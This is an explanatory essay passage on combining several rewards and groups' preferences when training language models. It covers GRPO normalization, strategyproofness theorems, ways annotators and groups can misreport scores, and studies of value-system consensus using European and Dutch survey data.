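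Training with several rewards raises the same issue. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, compares a group of responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training pushes the model towards that response. With several rewards, the simplest approach is to add them up and normalize the total, but then the reward that varies most dominates the advantage.

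MO-GRPO (2025) divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them, so that all of them contribute evenly. The MO-GRPO paper reports that, on tasks including translation and instruction following, this kept training from improving one reward at the expense of the others. GDPO (2026) also normalizes each reward separately, but does so to preserve differences that are lost when the total is normalized. Suppose two responses to a prompt are scored on two rewards, each either 0 or 1, and the first response fails on both. If the second succeeds on one, the totals are 0 and 1. If it succeeds on both, they are 0 and 2. Normalizing the total gives −1 and 1 in both cases, so the model gets the same push for one success as for two. Normalizing each reward before adding gives −1 and 1 in the first case and −2 and 2 in the second. The GDPO paper reports better results than GRPO on tool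 use, mathematics and coding.

These rewards measured qualities of a response, such as correctness, format or length. If they instead came from groups of people, separate normalization would give every group the same spread, as Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord recommend. It would also bring rank reversal into training. Treating the three groups' scores as rewards and adding up the separately normalized values gives these advantages:

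| | Without D | With D |
|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Response B | 0.09 | 1.48 |
| Response C | −1.27 | 1.60 |
| Response D | | −4.19 |

Training pushes the model away from C when D is left out of the sample, but pushes it toward C most strongly when D is included. Adding the raw scores before scaling them would keep A ahead in both cases. Some of these effects will cancel out over many prompts, but not if the same groups tend to have extreme dislikes.

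Dividing by the spread within each prompt also inflates trivial differences. If group 3's reward model scored one response 5.1 and the other three 5.0, the favoured response would be about 2.3 standard deviations above the rest, as if the group strongly preferred it. Computing each group's standard deviation over a large, fixed set of prompts and responses would avoid this and keep one bad sample from changing every group's scale. Some training methods with max-type distances instead keep a running estimate of the scale, which is steadier than recalculating it for every prompt but still changes as the model does.

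## Can people gain by misreporting their preferences?

In every example so far, people have reported their scores honestly. But a group that knows how a developer will combine the scores can often get a better result by misreporting its own. Normalization prevents the crudest form of misreporting, but several others remain possible.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that a voting rule with at least three possible winners is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which the same person's favourite always wins. The theorem assumes that people may rank the options in any order and that the rule doesn't use chance.

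People can gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda count. In the earlier vote, three people ranked the responses A, B, C and two ranked them B, C, A, so B won by 7 points to A's 6. If the three people who prefer A move B to last place, A wins with 6 points, ahead of C with 5 and B with 4. Standard reward models follow Borda, so annotators have the same incentive to misreport, as *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) notes, drawing on earlier work.

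Using scores instead of rankings can avoid Arrow's theorem, but it doesn't stop people from gaining by misreporting. Suppose a score-based rule were strategyproof. You could then turn any ranking into scores with a fixed formula, such as 10 for first place, 9 for second and so on, and apply the rule. The result would be a strategyproof voting rule, which would have to be a dictatorship or have at most two possible winners. Scores also create new ways to misreport, because people can rank the options honestly but change the gaps between their scores.

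Adding chance helps a little, but Gibbard showed in 1978 that a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules that only choose between two fixed options. The simplest such lottery picks a group at random and uses that group's favourite response. The grieving user would then get response A two thirds of the time and response C one third of the time. Response B, the compromise, would never be chosen, and some group would get its worst response every time.

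### Four kinds of manipulation

People can influence a distance method in four main ways:

- inflating their scale by multiplying all their scores
- exaggerating within a fixed range
- misstating weights or targets
- proposing extra responses that move the ideal point or stretch someone's range.

A group can gain by inflating its scale only if the method uses raw scores. With p = 2, A overtakes B if group 1 doubles its scores, but min-max normalization cancels the doubling.

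Min-max normalization doesn't stop a group from exaggerating scores that fall between its best and worst. With p = 2, B wins with a distance of 0.835, compared with 1 for A. If group 1 reports B as 2 instead of 6, B's distance rises to 1.203 and A wins. Group 1's true scores are 10 for A and 6 for B, so it gains four points. Reporting B as 4 would have been enough. Group 3 loses five points and can't prevent this, since B's distance would still be 1.118 even if group 3 gave B a 10.

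In TOPSIS with vector normalization, group 3 can gain by misreporting instead. A leads B by only 0.004, but if group 3 reports B as 7 instead of 6, B leads by 0.568 to 0.540. VIKOR with v = 0.5 is harder to manipulate in this example. B stays in the lead until group 1 lowers it to its worst score, at which point VIKOR's formula divides zero by zero.

If every group exaggerates as much as possible, each gives every response either the highest or the lowest score, so every regret becomes 0 or 1. With equal weights and any finite p, the winner is the response that the most groups give the highest score. This is approval voting, in which each voter approves or disapproves of every option. The developer's choice of p then has no effect, even if she chose p = 2 to give large individual losses more weight.

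In goal programming, groups can gain by exaggerating their targets. With targets of 7, B wins because its total shortfall is 3 and A's is 6. If groups 1 and 2 raise their targets to 9, B's shortfall becomes 7 and A wins. Group 3 can't counter this by raising its own target, since that adds the same amount to both totals.

A group can gain by proposing extra responses even if everyone reports honest scores. Group 3 would have gained from proposing response D, the crude joke, because with p = 1 and min-max normalization, adding D made C win. An extra response can also move the ideal point. Suppose group 1 scores two responses 6 and 8, and group 2 scores them 9 and 6. With p = 2 and raw scores, the first response wins, at a distance of 2 to the second's 3. Group 1 then proposes a third response, which it scores 10 and group 2 scores 1. The ideal for group 1 rises from 8 to 10, the first two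 distances become 4 and 3.61, and the second response wins, which group 1 prefers to the first. The third response loses, at a distance of 8. Fixing the ideal point and ranges in advance prevents this, as long as the people who fix them aren't trying to steer the result.

### Medians, means and midpoints

Honest reports are easier to get when people report a position instead of scores. Suppose three people want replies with a formality of 2, 4 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows the result under each distance when all three report honestly, when only the third exaggerates, and when everyone reports strategically until nobody can gain by changing their report.

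| | Honest reports | Third person reports 10 | Everyone reports strategically |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (median) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| p = 2 (mean) | 5 | 5.33 | 4 |
| p = infinity (midpoint of the extremes) | 5.5 | 6 | 5 |

Exaggerating brings the mean and the midpoint closer to what the third person wants, but it doesn't move the median. The third person could change the median only by reporting less than 4, which would make the result worse for them.

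When everyone reports strategically under the mean, the first person reports 0, the third reports 10, and the second reports 2 to bring the result back to 4. The midpoint does worse because, whenever one person wants less than 5 and another wants more, they report 0 and 10, and the result is 5 regardless of anyone's exact preferences.

Hervé Moulin explained in 1980 why medians have this advantage. He assumed that preferences are single-peaked, meaning each person has one ideal position and likes a result less the further it is from that position in either direction. This excludes someone who likes both 0 and 10 better than 5, so the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply. Moulin proved that any strategyproof rule that uses only people's ideal positions and treats everyone alike must be a median of their reports and some fixed extra votes. For example, a developer who wants to favour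 moderate formality could add two fixed votes at 5, which would change the result here from 4 to 5.

This is a good reason to use p = 1 for positions, but it doesn't apply to a table of scores. With raw scores and p = 1, A beats B by 20 to 18 in total, and group 3 can make B win by reporting B's score as 10 instead of 6.

The result also weakens when people care about several features. A developer can take the median report for each feature separately, and this stays strategyproof if a person's ideal for one feature doesn't depend on the others. But if someone wants formal replies to be short and casual ones to be long, the best length for them to report depends on how formal they expect the reply to be.

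Taking the median of each feature separately can also give a result that everyone likes less than another option. Suppose replies are scored from 0 to 1 on humour, practical advice and quotations, and each of three people wants a 1 on a different feature and a 0 on the other two. The median for every feature is 0, and a reply with those scores is at a straight-line distance of 1 from each person's ideal. A reply that scores one third on every feature is only about 0.82 away, so all three people prefer it if they judge replies by this distance. The developer could instead minimize the total straight-line distance to everyone's ideal, but people can then sometimes gain by misreporting if there are two or more features.

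### Who sets the weights?

Operations researchers have studied manipulation mostly in ordinary multicriteria decisions. Sasaki (2023), in *Strategic manipulation in group decisions with pairwise comparisons*, remarks that dishonest individuals have received very little attention in group decisions based on comparing options in pairs. There is more research on manipulating weights. When each criterion represents a group of people, the developer normally sets the weights, so she may be the one who manipulates the result.

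In *Strategic weight manipulation in multiple attribute decision making*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2018) measure how far someone can move an option's rank by choosing the weights. They use optimization to find the best and worst ranks the option can reach, which they call its ranking range. They tested the method on 50 universities, using six indicators such as prizes and publications. One university ranked seventh in a weighted average with equal weights, but other weights could move it anywhere from second to 47th.

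Dong and colleagues compared this with an ordered weighted average, which assigns weights to an option's highest score, second-highest score and so on, rather than to particular criteria. With the ordered average, the same university's range shrank to between fourth and tenth place. Ranges were also much narrower on average in tests on random data.

An ordered average suits groups of people because its weights can't be assigned to particular groups. They only set how much the worst-served group counts compared with the others. Equal weights give p = 1, and putting all the weight on the largest regret gives p = infinity. In the grieving-user example, a developer can make any of the three responses win a weighted sum by choosing the ordinary weights. With ordered weights she can't put C ahead of A, because C's normalized regrets from largest to smallest are 1, 1 and 0, while A's are 1, 0 and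 0. But an ordered average can't directly give larger groups more weight, and it doesn't stop groups from misreporting their scores.

In *Multiple Attribute Strategic Weight Manipulation With Minimum Cost* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2018), an analyst averages weights from several decision makers, and a manipulator pays them to change their weights. Some decision makers state only a range for a weight, such as 0.1 to 0.3, and the manipulator can choose any value in that range for free. In an example with three experts, the manipulator could get some desired rankings at no cost but could not get others however much they paid. Changing the result cost more on average under the ordered version. A developer can reduce this risk by fixing exact weights before anyone sees the scores. *An evolutionary strategic weight manipulation approach for multi-attribute decision making* (Dutta, Dao and colleagues)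 studies the same kind of manipulation in TOPSIS.

### Strategic annotators in RLHF

Annotators usually compare responses instead of scoring them, but they can still mislead a reward model. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that an annotator's reward for a response is a weighted sum of known features, and that a strategic annotator answers as if their weights were different. In an example with numbers from one of their proofs, a balanced response scores 1/2 on both warmth and detail, and a warmer one scores 3/4 on warmth and 0 on detail. Annotator 1 cares only about warmth and annotator 2 only about detail, so the balanced response has the higher total reward (1 versus 3/4). If annotator 1 pretends to dislike detail as much as they like warmth, the balanced response's reported total falls to 1/2, and the warmer one wins because its total is still 3/4. Annotator 1's true reward rises from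 1/2 to 3/4, while annotator 2's falls from 1/2 to 0.

A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the lowest reward and so gives people a reason to appear worse off than they are. Suppose annotator 2 now cares equally about warmth and detail. Honest answers again lead to the balanced response. But if annotator 1 pretends to dislike detail, the balanced response appears to give them a reward of 0, so the method switches to the warmer response.

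Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k annotators achieves no more than 1/k of the best possible average reward. Suppose each of ten annotators has a different favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and they all share a second choice worth almost 1 to everyone. A dictatorship or a random draw among the annotators picks somebody's favourite, which has an average reward of about 0.1, while the shared choice averages almost 1. A rule limited to two fixed responses does no better if neither of them is the shared choice. Strategyproofness can therefore rule out the response that a compromise method is meant to find.

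To avoid this result, they add assumptions and use medians. The developer estimates each annotator's feature weights from that annotator's comparisons, takes the median weight for each feature, and trains the model to maximize the resulting reward. To allow for estimation errors, she judges each policy by the least favourable medians consistent with the data.

The main added assumption is that the model can raise or lower the average level of each feature independently. Training then pushes a feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative. With perfect estimates, the method amounts to a majority vote for or against each feature. Exaggerating has no effect on such a vote, and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not rule out strategyproof votes between two outcomes. But real features are rarely so independent. For example, adding detail to a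 reply usually makes it longer.

The method is only approximately strategyproof when the weights are estimated. Estimation error can reverse the sign of an annotator's weak preference, and the annotator can make that less likely by exaggerating. With d features and n comparisons per annotator, the most anyone can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. The comparisons must also cover all the policies the model might adopt, including bad ones, because a lie could lead to any of them.

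The price of this protection is some loss of average reward. The bound on the loss is roughly proportional to

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

The second term grows with the number of annotators, so if their number doubles, keeping the term the same requires four times as many comparisons from each annotator. The first term comes from using medians instead of means, and in the paper it disappears as the number of annotators grows. This is true if people's weights are spread symmetrically around the mean, but not in general. Suppose 70% of annotators mildly dislike jokes, with a weight of −0.1, and 30% love them, with a weight of 1. The mean weight is 0.23 and the median is −0.1, however many annotators there are. The method would remove jokes even though including them gives a higher average reward.

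### Paying for influence

Payments can make honesty the best strategy while still selecting the option with the highest total. In a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, each person pays the amount by which their participation lowers the total for everyone else. Suppose the groups' scores for the responses to the grieving user are dollar values. If every group reports honestly, A wins, and group 3 pays nothing because A would have won without it. If group 3 instead reports a score of 10 for B so that B wins, the other two groups' total falls from $19 to $12, so group 3 pays $7 for an improvement worth only $5 to it.

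Kleine Buening and colleagues cite several papers that extend such payments to training language models, but they think financial incentives are often impractical. Payments give people's scores a common unit, which ratings lack. However, that unit is willingness to pay, so a rich group can outbid a poorer group that cares more. Another proposal they cite, by Shugang Hao and Lingjie Duan, encourages honesty by giving more weight over time to the annotator who proves most accurate. That makes sense for factual questions but not for differences in taste.

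### A game that ends in a compromise

Strategyproofness requires honesty to be the best strategy whatever others do. A developer could adopt a weaker requirement and design a game that produces the right result when everyone plays strategically. Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, propose such a game for two people. They measure a person's satisfaction with an option by the share of all options that the person likes no better than that one. The right result is the compromise, which is the option that makes the less satisfied person as satisfied as possible.

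In the multimatum, person 1 proposes a set of options. Person 2 can choose one of them, which ends the game, or reply with a set that is at least as large. Person 1 must then choose from that set.

Suppose two people are deciding how formal replies should be, and person 1 wants 0 while person 2 wants 10. If person 1 offers everything from 0 to 3, person 2 counters with 7 to 10, and person 1 has to take 7. If person 1 offers 0 to 6, person 2 takes 6. Person 1 does best by offering 0 to 5, and person 2 then takes 5. Person 1 has a reason to be generous because person 2 can answer a selfish offer with an equally selfish one. Echenique and Núñez prove that, under fairly general conditions, the game's equilibrium outcomes are exactly the compromises.

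The game also works in a case where asking people for their ideals would fail. If person 2 wants 5, the compromise is 3.33, which each person likes better than two thirds of the scale. If a developer computed the compromise from reported ideals, person 2 could claim to want 10 and get 5. In the game, person 1 can offer a set that holds person 2 to 3.33.

This reasoning requires both people to know each other's preferences and to think several moves ahead. Echenique and Núñez suggest testing the game in experiments, and they expect it would be difficult to extend to many people. The game might suit representatives of two organized groups who are negotiating a default setting, but not thousands of annotators working separately. Someone must also choose how to measure the size of a set. Echenique and Núñez prove that a suitable measure can turn any Pareto-optimal option into a compromise, if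 neither person already has their favourite. Whoever chooses the measure therefore has about as much power as someone who chooses the targets in goal programming. Formality has a natural measure, but a set of written replies doesn't, since near-copies could make it look larger.

### Who would bother to misreport?

Paid annotators probably have little reason to be strategic. They typically don't know how others answered or how the developer will combine the answers, and each has little influence on the final model. Carelessness is probably a bigger problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that annotators might systematically misreport to reinforce narratives they favour, but they analyse this possibility without measuring how often it happens. An annotator's influence also depends on the rule used to combine answers. One annotator among 10,000 can hardly move a mean, but can alone move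 the midpoint of the extremes or determine the largest regret.

Organized groups are a more serious concern. If a developer invites the public to rate answers on abortion or immigration and publishes the rule for combining the ratings, campaigners can work out which ratings would move the result furthest their way and share them with their supporters. Keeping the rule secret would make this harder, but it would also prevent honest participants from checking the result.

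Strada, Ernst and colleagues (2024), in *Detection of decision-making manipulation in the pairwise comparisons method*, describe three simple ways to manipulate pairwise comparisons and train neural networks to detect them. But on matters of taste, someone who exaggerates can give exactly the same answers as someone with extreme but sincere views, so a developer who discards suspicious ratings may exclude the minority she wanted to protect.

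On a single scale, no group of people with single-peaked preferences can coordinate their reports to move the median in a way that benefits all of them. But the median doesn't protect against fake participants. If the person who wants a formality of 9 creates two more accounts that both report 10, the five reports are 2, 4, 9, 10 and 10, and the median rises from 4 to 9. A developer who consults the public should verify that each account belongs to a different person. She could also invite people at random instead of accepting volunteers, so that a campaign can't decide how many of its supporters take part.

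## What has been found when these methods combine people's values?

Most tests of distance methods on real disagreement use surveys about values. Surveys avoid some of the strategic problems, because respondents rarely know anyone will combine their answers into a consensus. But researchers have to convert answers about religion or energy policy into numbers, and several results below depend on the conversion.

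### Value systems as tables

Lera-Leri and colleagues describe a value system with two tables. The first contains judgments of how much performing each action promotes or demotes each value, on a scale from −1 to 1, with another number for not performing it. People can share a value and still fill in this table differently. At a funeral, for example, wearing black shows respect in Western cultures, while Asian cultures often favour white. The second table contains priorities, given as numbers from 0 to 1 for how strongly someone prefers one value to another, where 0.5 means indifference.

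The method combines the judgments first and the priorities second. In each step, it looks for the consensus table that minimizes

[w₁ × G₁ + w₂ × G₂ + … + wₙ × Gₙ]^(1/p)

where w₁ is the first person's weight and G₁ adds up the gaps between that person's entries and the consensus entries, each raised to the power p. Lera-Leri and colleagues prove that this is a regression problem, which has the form

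minimize ‖Ax − b‖ₚ

Here x is the unknown consensus, b lists everybody's entries, and A repeats the consensus once per person so that the subtraction gives each person's gaps from it. Each person's rows in A and b are multiplied by w^(1/p). Linear programming solves the problem for p = 1 and p = infinity, and p = 2 gives the weighted mean. For other values of p, an existing algorithm repeatedly solves weighted versions of the p = 2 problem. The method works for any p, whereas González-Pachón and Romero's earlier one handled only p = 1 and p = infinity.

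For any finite p, each entry of the consensus depends only on people's answers for that entry, so the problem splits into a smaller one for each entry.

### Thirty-four European countries

The 2022 test treated each of 34 countries in the European Values Study as one person. A country's priority for religiosity over permissiveness was the share of its respondents who called religion important in their lives, from 0.22 in Czechia to 0.94 in Georgia. The judgments came from questions about whether same-sex couples are as good parents as other couples and whether divorce can be justified. Religious respondents' answers became the country's judgments under religiosity, and other respondents' answers became those under permissiveness. Lera-Leri and colleagues present this as an illustration of the method, not a finding about European values.

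In a follow-up, Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, added results for p = 2 and p = 3. The consensus priorities for religiosity were:

| p | Equal weights | Weights by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| infinity | 0.580 | 0.580 |

With population weights, the consensus favours permissiveness at p = 2 and religiosity at p = 3. Germany, France and Britain all lean towards permissiveness and lose influence as p rises. The two columns end at the same number because the weights have no effect at p = infinity.

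The consensus of 0.580 is halfway between Georgia's 0.94 and Czechia's 0.22. These two countries have about 2% of the 687 million people in the study's countries, yet they alone determine the result. If the other 32 countries had all reported 0.30, the consensus would still be 0.580. It would be hard to tell the other 98% that this is the fairest outcome, since Georgia and Czechia have the most extreme answers but aren't badly off in any obvious sense.

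The result for p = 1 with equal weights is fragile for another reason. The number of countries is even, and the middle two are Lithuania at 0.48 and Russia at 0.51. Every number between them gives the same total gap. The 2022 paper reports a slight preference for religiosity because the software returned 0.504, but 0.49 would fit the data equally well and would favour permissiveness.

A similar tie affects the judgments at p = infinity. For non-religious people's view of divorce, the 2022 paper gives a consensus of 0.234 and the 2024 paper gives 0.159, although the country data appear to be the same. Both can be correct because the largest gap in the table concerns same-sex parenting. Non-religious respondents scored −0.85 on that issue in Azerbaijan and 0.70 in Iceland, so at least one country must be 0.775 or more from any consensus. Any consensus on divorce between about −0.02 and 0.33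 keeps every other gap below 0.775, and the method gives no basis for choosing a value within that range. The same flaw made p = infinity perform badly on the Swedish forest plan.

The crude labels also make some results hard to interpret. At p = infinity, the consensus judgment of same-sex parenting under permissiveness is −0.077. This number reflects the views of non-religious respondents, many of whom disapprove of same-sex parents, but under its label it means that such parenting goes slightly against permissiveness.

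Treating each country as one person can also affect the result. With population weights and p = 2, the consensus of 0.495 is the estimated share of inhabitants who consider religion important. If each inhabitant had a separate column with a 1 or a 0, p = 2 would give the same answer. But p = 1 would give 0, because slightly more than half would have a 0, and p = infinity would give 0.5.

### Where does "egalitarian" begin?

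Lera-Leri and colleagues also classify the values of p between the utilitarian p = 1 and the egalitarian p = infinity. They compute the consensus for many values of p and find the one whose consensus is equally far from those at both extremes. They call values of p below this transition point utilitarian and values above it egalitarian. They also identify a limit point beyond which raising p barely changes the consensus.

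For the European data with population weights, the transition point was between p = 2 and p = 3, and the limit points were p = 6 for priorities and p = 7 for judgments. In the 2022 paper, p = 2.5 counted as egalitarian for the judgments but slightly utilitarian for the priorities. The researchers therefore advise decision makers to plot both sets of distances before choosing p, and they allow a different p for each step.

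These plots are useful for seeing how sensitive a result is. The labels are less useful, because they describe where a consensus lies between two others and don't show how anyone fares under it. The labels can also depend on an arbitrary choice between tied solutions. With equal weights, the priority for religiosity at p = 2 is 0.535. If the software returns 0.504 for p = 1, the halfway point is 0.542 and p = 2 counts as utilitarian. If it returns 0.48, which is an equally good solution, the halfway point is 0.53 and p = 2 counts as egalitarian.

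*Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) recommends p = 1 when people's values are similar or when participants represent the population well, and p = infinity when minorities need special care, as with funding for ramps that only some residents use. For cases in between, such as a vote in which wealthier residents are more likely to take part, it suggests an intermediate p to give underrepresented people more influence.

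But a high p gives influence to whoever is furthest from the rest. In the decision about ramps, that could be a resident who opposes all public spending. A high p also can't correct for low turnout among poorer residents unless their values are unusual. Weighting participants by how underrepresented their income group is would address the problem directly, with any finite p.

### A Dutch energy plan

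The 2024 paper adds data from individuals. In 2020, the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked residents to divide 100 points among six energy policies and explain their choices in writing. The policies included letting the municipality take the lead, letting residents generate their own energy and leaving energy to the market. In earlier work, researchers had identified five values in the explanations and estimated how each resident ranked them. To estimate the rankings, they started from a table of which values were relevant to which policies, corrected it where a resident's explanation contradicted it, and gave each value the points of all the policies it supported.

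Lera-Leri and colleagues combined the rankings of 795 residents. A lower number means a higher position:

| p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| infinity | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

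Going from p = 1 to p = infinity reduced the largest gap between a resident and the consensus from 3 places to 2, and raised the average gap by only 8%. But the last row ranks all five values equally, so the municipality learns nothing from it. With hundreds of people, someone will probably rank each value first and someone else will rank it last, so every value's midpoint is the middle of the ranking.

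Combining residents' tables of links between values and options gave no useful information at p = 1 or p = infinity. A table entry is 1 if a resident considered a value relevant to an option and 0 otherwise. Only 45.2% of residents made the most common link, between leadership and letting the municipality take the lead. Since no link reached half, p = 1 gave a consensus of all zeros, in which no value is relevant to any option. At p = infinity every entry was 0.5, because at least one resident made each link and at least one did not. The average gap rose from about 0.09 to 0.5. Only the mean kept any useful information, because its entries were the shares of residents who made each link.

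For yes-or-no data, a developer gains little from treating p as a moral choice. She could learn more from the shares and decide separately how to protect the minority.

### What do people call the best compromise?

None of these tests asked people which way of combining their values they would accept. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked participants in the United States a related question. Participants chose the "best compromise" from three proposals that a local health department was considering. Each proposal would benefit three groups of equal size, and the benefit was shorter waits for an appointment, less travel, cheaper visits or more years of life, depending on the version.

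The researchers wanted to know whether people's choices followed the sum of the benefits or their product, which the Nash solution maximizes. Suppose one proposal saves two groups 101 minutes of travel each and a third group 1 minute, while another saves each group 51 minutes. The first proposal has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

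Moore and colleagues generated all 19,657 distinct scenarios with benefits of 1, 51 or 101, and found 162 in which the proposal with the largest sum was different from the one with the largest product. They tested 18 of these, along with 11 in which the same proposal had both the largest sum and the largest product. Some versions included charts to help people take in nine numbers at once. In one chart, the proposal with the largest sum covered the largest area. In another, each proposal was a box, and the one with the largest product had the largest volume.

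| Chart shown | Chose the largest product | Chose the largest sum | Chose the best option when both rules agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 76% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 42% |

The first two columns show how people answered when the rules disagreed, and random guessing would give 33% in every column. Participants chose the product's answer far more often than the sum's, even when they saw the area chart, which should have helped the sum. Without a chart, people did only slightly better than chance when both rules agreed, so many of them probably struggled with the numbers.

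The product also beat two other rules in scenarios where they gave different answers from it. One maximizes the smallest benefit, and the other subtracts a penalty for inequality from the sum. The product beat the second rule at every penalty size the researchers tested, except those where the two rules always gave the same answer.

This is good evidence against p = 1 as a model of what people mean by a compromise, but it doesn't show that they would favour a larger p. Moore and colleagues didn't test distances from an ideal, which can rank proposals differently from the product. If the travel example had a third proposal that saved the groups 1, 1 and 51 minutes, the ideal would be 101, 101 and 51. With p = 2 and raw scores, the uneven proposal is 50 from the ideal and the even one is 71 from it, so compromise programming ranks the uneven one higher, as the sum does. With min-max normalization,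 it ranks the even one higher, as the product does. Moore and colleagues have published their data, so someone could check which version fits people's answers best.

The result also may not carry over to AI. The word "compromise" may suggest that everyone should get something, and participants might have answered differently if asked which proposal the department should adopt. They were also outsiders with nothing at stake. Finally, the scenarios had a natural disagreement point, zero minutes saved, whereas ratings of chatbot responses have none.

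Moore and colleagues looked for similar conflicts in three existing datasets on values and moral judgments. The sum and the product gave different results in 1,521 of 98,694 cases (1.5%) in one dataset, 3 of 291 (1.0%) in another and 89 of 12,600 (0.7%) in the third. In randomly generated scenarios with benefits from 1 to 101, they gave different results 17% of the time. The choice of rule may therefore matter less often than the theory suggests, though the rate depends heavily on how researchers turn each dataset into scores.

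The study also tested language models on the scenarios, using written descriptions of the calculations instead of charts. GPT-4 favoured the product even more than people did. But on the simpler scenarios where both rules agreed, it beat chance in only one of the four versions. The model dates from June 2023, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

### Can values be combined like preferences?

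Abia Alonso and colleagues argue that ordinary methods for combining preferences "cannot be readily applied" to value systems, because those methods rank options as single units, whereas a value also contains judgments about actions. They say that research on preferences emphasizes classical axioms, while people who combine values should care more about ethical properties and what the result is for. They criticize Lera-Leri and colleagues for proposing their method without studying its ethical properties or saying which uses suit it.

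A longer version of the paper, *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025), gives an example in which two people both consider security the most important value. One thinks widespread gun ownership promotes it, and the other thinks strict gun control does. A consensus will put security first, as both want, but its judgment about guns may be one that neither holds. If their judgments are 1 and −1, for instance, the midpoint is 0, which means that guns have no bearing on security.

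Lera-Leri and colleagues do combine judgments as well as priorities, so the first objection applies more to plain voting rules than to their method. But combining the two tables separately creates a further problem. Suppose two people evaluate a plan to let residents carry pepper spray:

| | Weight on security | Weight on freedom | Effect on security | Effect on freedom | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
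| Person 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −1 | 0.62 |
| Person 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.62 |
| Consensus | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The overall score is the sum of the effects, each multiplied by its weight. Both people support the plan, but for opposite reasons. For every p above 1, the consensus is halfway between their values in each column, and the resulting score is against the plan. The method can therefore reverse a unanimous decision even though each of its steps preserves unanimity.

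Abia Alonso and colleagues propose a principle to guard against this, called minimal decision divergence. It defines the distance between two value systems as how differently they would decide, and the best consensus as the one whose decisions are closest to everybody's own. In the example, it would favor a consensus that supports the plan. They haven't yet built a method that applies the principle, and they expect one to need more data and computing power than a general method. It also requires a known list of decisions. A city dividing up a budget has such a list, but the developer of a language model that answers arbitrary questions doesn't, and would have to test it on a sample.

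They also suggest splitting a disputed value in two. "Public security" and "personal security" could be separate values, and the two people in the gun example would then rank them differently. This makes the disagreement visible and keeps the consensus meaningful. Another option is to leave out any value that people interpret too differently, but these would often be the values that most need a decision.

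### Several agreements

*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* gives up on a single consensus and lets people form groups, each with its own agreed value system. Everyone has a tolerance for how far an agreement may be from their own judgments, and another for how far it may be from their priorities. The procedure links people whose value systems are within both people's tolerances, and then repeats three steps:

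1. Each person moves a little towards the people they are linked to.
2. Each person also moves back towards their original position, by an amount that shrinks over time.
3. The procedure drops links between people who are now too far apart and adds links between people who have come close enough.

People who remain connected, directly or through others, end up with the same value system. Because the third step compares people's current positions, a series of small moves can take someone further from their original position than their tolerance allows. The paper defines an acceptable agreement as one within everyone's tolerance, but its update rule doesn't check for this.

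A person's loss from an agreement is the sum of

((agreed entry − own entry) / (1 − own weight on that value))²

so people lose more when the agreement changes a value they care about. Suppose two friends both rate private cars 3 out of 7 for safety, and their weights on safety are 0.6 and 0.3. An agreed rating of 5 costs the first friend 25 and the second about 8. Within each group, the procedure minimizes the total loss, which amounts to p = 2 with extra influence for people who care more.

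The same formula applies to the weights themselves, where it gives extreme positions a great deal of influence. A country with Georgia's weights of 0.94 and 0.06 loses about 35 times as much from a given shift as an evenly divided country, so it has about 35 times as much influence on the agreement. People who knew this would have a strong reason to claim that they care about only one value.

The researchers tested the method on 876 of the Dutch residents and on 36 European countries. No one had measured either group's tolerance, so the researchers based it on the distances between all pairs of value systems. At the strictest setting, a quarter of pairs were within tolerance of each other, and the residents formed 45 groups, with one large group and many people on their own. When half the pairs were within tolerance, there were 8 groups, and when three quarters were, there were 3. At the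 same settings, the countries formed 11 groups, then 2, then 1.

One group of countries was mostly Western, and the other was mostly Eastern but included Italy and Portugal. Religious people rate same-sex parenting at −0.62 in one group's agreement and at 0.11 in the other's. The paper attributes the higher ratings to the more religious group, but the labels seem to be swapped, because the 2022 country figures show the opposite pattern. Both groups rate divorce more favourably than same-sex parenting.

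The paper compares people's utilities (their losses with a minus sign) under several agreements with those under Lera-Leri and colleagues' single consensus. For the Dutch residents' judgments, the consensus at p = infinity gave everyone a utility between −12.33 and −8, so nobody did extremely badly, but most residents did better with several agreements. The consensus at p = 1 gave the widest range, with very low utilities for some people. For the residents' priorities, the two strictest settings narrowed the range considerably. For the countries, even two agreements gave a much narrower range than a single consensus.

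Some improvement is inevitable, since putting every person in their own group would give everyone a perfect utility of 0. The comparison also favours the new method because the utilities square each gap, while p = 1 minimizes gaps without squaring them. A fairer baseline is the new method's result when everyone is in one group. Compared with that, stricter tolerances gave more residents high utilities for their judgments but left the range about the same.

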